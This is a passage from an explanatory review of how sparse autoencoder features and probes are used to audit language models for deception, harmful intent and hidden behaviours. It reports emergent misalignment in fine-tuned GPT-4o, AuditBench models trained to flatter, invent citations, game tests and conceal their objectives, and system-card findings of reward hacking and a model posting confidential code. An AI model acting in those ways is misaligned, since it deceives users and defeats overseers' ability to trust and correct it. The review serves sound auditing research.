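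The most common problem was that features were too broad. In 55% of the combinations, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The feature for B, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that such features mean roughly "the letter near the start". In their first-letter test, Chanin and colleagues had focused mainly on the tokens that a letter feature misses.

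The next table shows how the result depends on sparsity. It gives averages over the 26 letters for the feature whose encoder direction is closest to the probe's. The last column is the probability that this feature is active when a feature for part of the letter is active.

| TopK dictionary | L0 | F1 of the letter feature | F1 with four more features | Active alongside a narrower feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
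| 4,000 features | 40 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 65,000 features | 40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| 65,000 features | 160 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| 65,000 features | 640 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.99 |

At an L0 of 640, the letter feature is almost always active when its narrower features are, as a parent feature should be. But its precision is only 0.16 because it is also active on many other letters, much like the meaningless parent that Cao and colleagues found. The four extra features help little, perhaps because the combination again requires all of them to be active.

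Zhang and colleagues then tested 1,614 pairs of broad and narrow concepts in each dictionary, such as words that start with S and words that start with "st". The narrow concept's feature lay inside the broad concept's feature in only 0.8% of cases. In 39%, both concepts had the same feature. In 29%, they had different features and neither lay inside the other. In most of the remaining cases, the broad concept had no usable feature.

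Pairs based on meaning did somewhat better. For lists of words within a wider group, such as weekdays within time, the features were nested in 12% of cases and separate in 60%. As a control, Zhang and colleagues replaced the narrower list with random words from the group, and the share of separate features fell to 13%. The separation therefore depends on what the words mean, not just on the method. A dictionary can evidently have a feature for weekdays and another for time without the time feature covering weekdays.

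The match was better when the search started from features instead of human concepts. This search covered pairs in which a narrower feature lay inside a broader one that was active on less than 1% of tokens. In 70% of the 40 pairs tested, the narrower feature was a specific case of the broader one, as with features for Reuters and CNN inside a feature for news media. So the dictionaries do contain hierarchies, but often not the ones a tester chooses in advance. All of these inputs were isolated tokens, so the results may not apply to concepts that depend on a whole sentence.

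In vision, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares a Matryoshka SAE with the biological classification of species. The SAE was trained on embeddings of iNaturalist photographs, with nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 features. These sizes were meant to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each feature, the test takes the 16 photographs that activate it most and finds the lowest rank that each pair shares. The average depth of these ranks gives the feature's level in the classification.

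Features in the smaller dictionaries tended to sit higher in the classification, which suggests that nested training can produce something like a human hierarchy. But 16 photographs per feature cannot show whether a bird feature is active on all birds. The average depth can also be misleading. Suppose half of a feature's photographs show one species of orchid and the other half one species of beetle. Of the 120 pairs of photographs, 56 share a species, at depth 7, and 64 share nothing, at depth 0. The average is 3.3, close to the depth of a class, although the feature responds to only two species. Grandien and colleagues used co-activation instead and found that nested widths did not give a clear order between parents and children on CLIP.

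### Picking the best of many features

Chance matches can inflate the best feature's score considerably when the sample is small. Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 features with random activations, and a tester has 50 texts that mention a colour and 50 that do not. Each feature's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, and if the features are independent, the best will score about 0.75. With 1,000 texts of each kind, the standard deviation falls to about 0.013 and the best score to about 0.56. These figures are only a rough guide, because real features are not independent and are inactive on most texts.

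Peng and colleagues correct for this by using separate data for selection and testing, but choosing a dictionary requires the same separation. Kantamneni and colleagues warn that someone who tries many SAEs and reports only the best test score could wrongly conclude that SAEs beat the baselines. A tester can also shuffle the labels and repeat the entire search to estimate the score expected by chance.

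Testing a feature on separate data does not expose its reliance on an irrelevant pattern if the training and test data share that pattern. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset ended in a full stop more often than the human ones. The best feature for identifying headlines from the Obama years had an AUC of 0.78 and responded to strings of numbers.

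Changing the inputs can also reveal that a feature is narrow. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the "living room" texts into French, the AUC of the best feature fell from 0.99 to 0.64, because the feature did not activate on the French phrase. To test for colour in a similar way, one could choose a feature using texts about red and blue, then score it on texts about green and mauve. This would rule out a feature for only one or two colours, while a feature for any colour should pass.

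### Labels from the strongest examples

A label drawn from a feature's strongest examples can be wrong about the weaker ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to the name "Golden Gate Bridge" for this reason, arguing that most of that feature's activations have nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well activating texts fitted the labels of selected features. Such ratings measure precision but cannot reveal low recall, because they leave out texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature.

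Labels can also hide a good match. The feature that detected Italy with an AUC of 0.989 was automatically labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors", so Italy would seem to have no feature in a coverage test that relies on labels. The 60% figure for London boroughs could therefore be too low. It could also be too high if some of the counted features are active on only a few mentions of their borough.

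To measure how often such descriptions are accurate, Zhang and colleagues showed a language model 30 tokens that activated a feature and 30 that did not, and asked for a rule to tell them apart. The model produced a rule for 79% of randomly chosen features, but only 26% of the features had a rule that passed a test on new tokens. This test can still be too easy if its sample does not reflect the real proportions of tokens. For example, a rule for the B feature had an F1 of 0.93 on a held-out sample but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary.

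A sounder test uses labelled examples of the concept, so that the tester can measure recall, and keeps those examples in their natural proportions. It also samples the feature's activations at every strength. For colour, the tester would report the feature's recall on each colour alongside a linear probe's score.

None of the studies compared here tests colour at both the broad and narrow levels in a language model. Zhang and colleagues come closest, as their concepts include a list of colour words. But they have no separate concept for red or blue, and their wider groups are time, number, place and person, so colour appears at only one level. The table lists what the studies tested.

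| Study | Concepts and level | Model | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Templeton and colleagues | Narrow: boroughs, elements, cities, animals, foods | Claude 3 Sonnet | Features for about 60% of London boroughs; frequent concepts more likely to have one |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Broad and narrow, tested separately | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B | Sets of features at the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets |
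| Zhang and colleagues | One level: ten image classes | DINOv3 | F1 of 0.897 (TopK) and 0.752 (ReLU), against 0.998 for a linear classifier |
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Both: country and continent | GPT-2 small | Sets of features struggled to match neurons and fell well short of supervised directions |
| Chanin and colleagues | Both: first letters and words | Gemma-2-2B | No SAE matched the linear probes |
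| Zhang and colleagues | Both: first letters and prefixes | Gemma-2-2B | 5% of letters had a matching feature; 0.3% of letter and prefix pairs were nested |
| Zhang and colleagues | Both: word lists and wider groups | Gemma-2-2B | 12% of pairs nested, 60% separate |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* | Both: biological ranks | Vision-language model | Smaller nested dictionaries had broader features; recall not measured |
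| Peng and colleagues | Both: prefixes, places, species | Two text embedding models | Average F1 highest with 65,536 or 131,072 features |

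## What a missing feature tells an auditor

In several tests on broad concepts, no single feature matched the concept well, even though a linear probe on the same activations did. An auditor who searches a dictionary for a deception feature and finds none therefore needs to know how often the same search misses concepts that the model represents.

### How far an empty search should lower belief

Let p be the auditor's prior belief that the model represents the concept. Let m be the miss rate, the share of represented concepts for which the search finds no match, and let s be the share of absent concepts for which it correctly finds none. After an empty search, the belief should be

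pm / (pm + (1 − p)s)

With s at 98%, the results are:

| Miss rate | Belief after the search, from a prior of 50% | From a prior of 90% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 17% | 65% |
| 60% | 38% | 85% |
| 95% | 49% | 90% |

The 20% rate for narrow concepts and the 60% rate for broad concepts are illustrative. The 95% rate comes from the first-letter test on Gemma-2-2B, where only 5% of dictionary-letter pairs had a good match. When a search misses that often, failing to find a feature is almost no evidence that the model lacks the concept.

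Searching a second dictionary helps only if it misses different concepts from the first. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the model represents a broad concept, and each search independently misses 60% of such concepts. If neither search finds it, that chance falls to about 27%. Two dictionaries trained in the same way on the same text will probably miss many of the same concepts, so the chance stays closer to 38%, the figure after one failed search.

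The prior probability that a large language model represents a given concept should often be well above 50%. A model that can define deception and write convincing dialogue for a con man almost certainly represents deception somehow. The auditor usually wants to know whether the concept is active when the model deals with a user. Failing to find a feature for it is very little evidence about that, and mainly leaves the auditor with one fewer way to find out.

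### Possible explanations and how to tell them apart

The table lists the reasons why a search might find nothing, each with a check that helps to separate it from the others.

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label is wrong | Score every feature on labelled examples, ignoring its name | One feature does well under another name |
| The model lacks the concept | Train linear and nonlinear classifiers on the raw activations at several layers | None does better than it would with shuffled labels |
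| The dictionary comes from the wrong data or layer | Train it again on relevant texts, or at another layer, with the same width and sparsity | A matching feature appears |
| The concept is in the reconstruction error | Train one probe on the reconstruction and one on the error | Only the probe on the error works well |
| The concept has split | Count a text as a match if any one of a few features is active | Each feature covers one kind of case, and together they cover the concept |
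| A narrower feature has absorbed part of the concept | Measure a broad feature's recall on each kind of case | It covers most kinds but misses one, where a narrower feature supplies the broad direction |
| The concept is spread over a subspace | Train several dictionaries from different random starts | The subspace stays the same, but the features divide it differently each time |

Labels are the easiest thing to check. In their geometric study, Zhang and colleagues distinguish between finding the features that cover a concept and finding the concepts that describe a feature, and show that the two can disagree. In their example, three features cover all pictures of tigers, but one is also active on cars. A person might reasonably label that feature "car", and a search for "tiger" would then miss it.

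A linear probe can fail even when the model represents the concept. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single ReLU feature can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hull of the concept's cases does not intersect that of the other cases. A linear probe has the same limit. Suppose flattery lies at −1 along some direction, honest answers at 0 and concealment at +1. No single threshold puts both kinds of deception on one side and honesty on the other. Two features could separate them, one active below −0.5 and the other above 0.5, and so could a small nonlinear classifier. An auditor should therefore try a nonlinear classifier, or one probe for each kind of deception, before concluding that the information is absent.

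Unsuitable training data can cause a concept to end up in the reconstruction error, so these two explanations overlap. If a feature appears when the auditor retrains the dictionary on relevant texts at the same width, the data were the problem, but if it appears only in a wider dictionary, the original was too narrow. Before retraining, the auditor can quickly check for violations of Dorrell's optimality condition on the audited transcripts. Violations appeared on text unlike the training data, so finding many would suggest that the dictionary does not suit the transcripts.

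To tell splitting from absorption, the auditor needs to know which kind of deception each test case contains. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of flattering answers and 85% of false claims about having run a test, but on only 2% of forged citations. If another feature is active on the forged citations and its direction has a large component along the deception probe's direction, the cause is probably absorption. If three features are each active on one of these kinds and little else, the concept has split.

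Splitting is harder to tell from a concept manifold, because in both cases several features cover the concept. As with hues, the main clue is whether the same features recur when the auditor retrains the dictionary. The auditor should compare features that are about equally common, since rare ones vary more between runs anyway.

More than one explanation can be true at once, and a real case shows how hard it can be to choose between them.

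### Harmful intent in Gemma

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAE features could detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. A request counted as harmful if the user asked for help with something harmful, whether or not the model refused. The researchers expected features to have an advantage on unfamiliar texts, because a probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

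The training set had 4,046 examples. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Some harmful requests included a jailbreak, which is text written to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless examples looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. A further 3,850 examples tested generalisation, using requests from other sources, different jailbreaks and other kinds of harmless request that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat a text in capitals.

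A linear probe on the activations at layer 20 had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. The best single SAE feature did much worse and could not fit the training set. With five or more features, performance came close to the linear probe's, and about 20 features were enough to fit the training set. But these small groups were clearly worse on the unfamiliar examples, the opposite of what Smith and colleagues predicted.

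The experiment included versions of several checks in the table:

- **Missing information.** The linear probe rules out the idea that the activations contain no information about harmful intent.
- **Wrong data.** The original SAEs had learned from web text formatted as user requests, not from conversations. Further training on conversations closed about half of the gap to the linear probe, so the data explained part of the problem.
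- **Reconstruction error.** A probe on the original SAEs' reconstruction scored only 0.0018 below a probe on the raw activations on familiar test examples, but 0.048 below it on the unfamiliar ones. After the additional training, the second figure was still 0.039.

Smith and colleagues suggest several possible causes for the remaining gap. The dictionary may lack some of the simpler concepts that make up harmful intent, may represent them badly, or may represent accidental patterns just as well as meaningful ones. It is also possible that the SAE is working properly and the model has no single concept of harmful intent, so the probe combines many other concepts. They guess that several of these causes are involved.

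Their data are not enough to answer the last question, because the unfamiliar examples had new sources and disguises, but no kind of harm was left out of training entirely. If a probe trained on fraud and weapons, but not harassment, still detected harassment, that would be better evidence for something common to all harmful requests. Removing the probe's direction from the activations would show whether the model uses that information, if we then checked whether it treats harmful requests differently.

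The comparison may also make the linear probe look slightly better than it is. The team noticed from SAE features that only the harmless set contained questions, and they removed such differences before training the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to detect question marks.

### When a feature is found but misses cases

Finding a feature can mislead an auditor too. With the 60% miss rate from earlier, a match raises the auditor's belief that the model represents the concept from 50% to about 95%. But the feature may still be inactive in some cases where the concept is present, so an auditor who uses it as an alarm also needs to know its recall.

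The pattern of misses matters more than their number. Suppose a deception feature misses 40% of deceptive answers. If the misses are random and a model deceives in five conversations, the chance that the feature misses all five is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. Now suppose the misses are all forged citations, on which the feature never activates because a narrower feature has absorbed that part of the concept. An auditor relying on the deception feature will then never catch a model that deceives only by forging citations, however many conversations the auditor checks.

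A group of features can also give false assurance. In the harmful-intent experiment, the groups scored almost perfectly on familiar examples but did worse on new jailbreaks. An auditor who had tested them only on familiar examples would have trusted them too much.

### A persona feature linked to misalignment

A broad trait can sometimes be traced to a single feature. In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They trained versions of the model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and many of the results were malicious. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version trained on bad car advice suggested robbing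 a bank.

The researchers found candidate features by their change in activation, without searching for a feature by name. They ran an SAE with 2.1 million features on the model before and after the extra training, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen on 44 test questions. They then steered the original model with each of 1,000 candidates from this ranking, adding the feature's direction to the activations and measuring how often the answers became malicious. Subtracting the directions of the ten features with the strongest effect made the misaligned models behave better.

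The most effective of the ten features activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. The change in its average activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Its average activation also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas the ordinary tests detected no misalignment until 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

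This is the best evidence so far that a single feature can be useful for detecting a broad problem. But the feature represents a type of character, not misalignment in general. Steering with it increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase factual errors. No misaligned model's pattern of behaviour matched the effects of any single feature. Most of the other nine features concern sarcasm or fiction, and none has "misalignment" in its label, so searching the labels for that word would have missed them all.

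Steering also tests the effect of a feature's direction, not how reliably the feature activates on relevant cases. Steering with a composed feature that includes part of a general direction could make a model misbehave broadly, even if the feature does not activate on most bad answers. The evidence that the persona feature is active across many misaligned models therefore matters more to an auditor than the steering results. However, those models all came from similar training, so it is unclear how well the feature would detect misalignment with another cause.

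Wang and colleagues call their audit relatively straightforward because they already knew about the bad behaviour, could reproduce it easily, and had the model from before the change for comparison. When they ranked features using only the training texts, without the 44 test questions, the persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor who read all 100 descriptions might well have become suspicious. Wang and colleagues do not know how the later step, which tests whether a feature causes bad behaviour, would work without a known behaviour to measure.

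Later work suggests that the finding extends beyond GPT-4o. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) applied the same general approach to four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened features related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering with individual features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models back to nearly its original level.

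### Audits of models with hidden behaviours

Some audits test whether people can find a problem that someone else has planted. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how it was rewarded and to conceal this objective, then asked teams who did not know the objective to investigate the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. This shows that such an audit can succeed, but results from only four teams are weak evidence of how much SAEs or any other tool contributed.

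Teams cannot repeat an exercise like this once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) therefore describes AI agents that replace human auditors, and *AuditBench* extends the idea to 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each of 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and taught every model not to confess.

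An investigating agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, could talk to each model and use one extra tool. At the end, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool. With conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which generated many different texts for the model to complete, raised this to 58.0%.

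The SAE tool gave the agent descriptions of the features most active on 50 general questions, after a language model had filtered out grammatical features and incoherent groups. Overall, the tool gave little benefit on any type of model, but it did help the agent find one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation. The agent found it in 8 of 16 runs with the tool, compared with 1 of 16 by conversation, because features about regulation and criticism of government gave it ideas for questions. With each of two tools that generate varied prompts for the model, it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs. The SAE result may be somewhat optimistic, because this model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to tune their tools.

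A run with the SAE tool can fail even when the dictionary contains the relevant feature. One model wrote code that gave the expected answers to known tests without solving the problem. The tool showed the agent a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never found the cheating.

The 50 questions may also have caused failures. One model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. None of the tools that examine activations helped with it. A feature for this behaviour may not have activated on general questions. The auditor should therefore check that the test texts would bring out the concept before blaming the dictionary. The SAE was also trained on the original Llama model, so a concept that a model learned only during later training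 would have had no feature of its own.

These results probably do not settle how useful SAEs would be in an audit of a new commercial model. The behaviours were planted by brief, narrow training, which Sheshadri and colleagues think may make them easier to find. A more capable agent might also make better use of the same features.

### SAE features in system cards

Developers now use SAE features in the tests they run before releasing a model. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports these tests, Anthropic says it experimented with SAE features as practical tools to investigate the model's behaviour. It used them alongside other methods, including activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

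Anthropic's card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model receives rewards for its behaviour. According to *Section 4b*, part of a third-party summary of the card, an automated system used features for reward hacking, deception, awareness of being tested, and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists feature labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

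These labels are mostly narrower than "deception", and several such features together may cover more cases than a single broad one would. The features are most informative when they activate. Section 4a of the summary reports that features for concealment and manipulation were active when the model took reckless actions, such as posting confidential code publicly, and concludes that the model was aware of being deceptive. The activations alone are not enough to support that conclusion, because a feature's label might be wrong, and a feature for concealment could also be active when a model is only processing the idea of concealment.

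If none of these features activates during training, that should reassure a developer only to the extent that the features detect the kinds of deception that might occur there. The developer could measure their recall by adding staged examples of each kind to the transcripts and counting how many the system flags.

### Probes, dictionaries or groups of features

Researchers disagree about what an auditor should do when single features are unreliable. In their position paper, Peng and colleagues recommend using dictionaries to discover unknown concepts rather than to detect known ones. They argue that a probe on the raw activations has an inherent advantage in detection, because an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the activations it came from.

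An unreliable feature does less harm in discovery, because once it has suggested a concept, a person or another language model can label texts for that concept without the feature. For example, researchers used SAE features to look for what people prefer in chatbot answers, and found that people often preferred toxic answers in the preference data. Anyone can check this by labelling the answers for toxicity, even if the feature missed half of the toxic ones.

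But this check catches only concepts that a feature has wrongly suggested, so the auditor can miss a concept that no feature suggests. Narrower features may still lead the auditor to a broad concept that has no feature of its own.

Smith and colleagues draw a more pessimistic conclusion from similar evidence. They think that because people want to detect harmful intent, it is a problem if even a good SAE does not isolate it, whatever the reason. Their team decided to make basic SAE research a lower priority, but kept SAEs as a tool for exploring data and unexplained behaviour. They mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the related view that poor detection results matter little to someone who wants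 only unsupervised discovery, but still make SAEs much less useful for practical tasks.

Goodfire, a company that develops SAEs, argues that recent comparisons may have underestimated SAEs for real applications because they mostly used clean labels and texts similar to the training data. This objection is reasonable for some of the comparisons but less convincing for harmful intent, where Smith and colleagues deliberately changed the data and the linear probe's advantage grew.

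An auditor can also keep the dictionary and look for a group of features. The harmful-intent results offer some support for this, since five features did nearly as well as a linear probe on familiar examples. The auditor can inspect each feature in the group and remove one that responds to question marks, which is difficult with a probe that uses thousands of numbers.

The main objection is that choosing a group of features usually requires the same labelled examples as training a probe, so the dictionary loses the advantage of working without labels. Being able to inspect features may not be unique to dictionaries either, since Kantamneni and colleagues found similar accidental patterns by looking at the texts to which a linear probe gave its highest scores.

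Probes also have a weakness, because they can detect information the model does not use. A probe may detect that a request is harmful simply because the activations encode its words, even if nothing later in the model depends on harmfulness as such. A probe with an AUC of 0.999 would then be a good alarm for harmful requests but a poor account of how the model decides what to do. Supporters of probes can reply that an auditor who wants only an alarm does not need such an account. An auditor who wants to understand the model's reasoning can remove the probe's direction from the activations and see whether the behaviour changes.

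SAE features need the same test, because a standard SAE learns only to reconstruct activations. The persona features are more convincing than most because Wang and colleagues tested their effects on behaviour.

The evidence favours using a probe to detect a concept that the auditor can name and illustrate with examples. A group of features may then help explain what the probe has detected. Dictionaries are more useful when the auditor has no examples, especially when an earlier version of the model is available for comparison, as it was for GPT-4o.

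### What to report when no feature was found

An audit report should give the search's miss rate along with its result. The auditor can estimate this rate by running the same search on control concepts of similar breadth that a probe and an intervention have shown the model uses. If the search misses 12 of 20 controls, the estimated miss rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. An empty search for deception would then lower a 50% belief that the model uses that concept to between 27% and 45%. Even if the search finds all 20 controls, the true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

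The argument in Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 has a similar structure at a larger scale. According to a review by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic claims that an assessment which included interpretability work found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. It also claims that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from this kind of assessment. The second claim plays the same role as a low miss rate, because the absence of evidence would mean much less without it.

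The report should also describe the search in enough detail for someone else to repeat it. That includes the model version and layer, the dictionary's width, sparsity and training data, and whether the auditor searched by label or by example. It should define the concept, list the kinds of cases in the test set and give the recall on each. It should include how well a probe performed on the raw activations and on the reconstruction, and whether changing the activations along the probe's direction affected the model's behaviour.

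For an imaginary audit, the finding could read as follows:

> We found no single feature for deception in a dictionary of 65,000 features trained on web text at layer 20. The same search missed 12 of 20 broad concepts that the model is known to use. A linear probe detected staged deception with an AUC of 0.97, and removing the probe's direction made the model deceive less often. We conclude that the model uses information about deception that this dictionary does not isolate in one feature. We have not tested whether the model deceives users in ordinary conversations.
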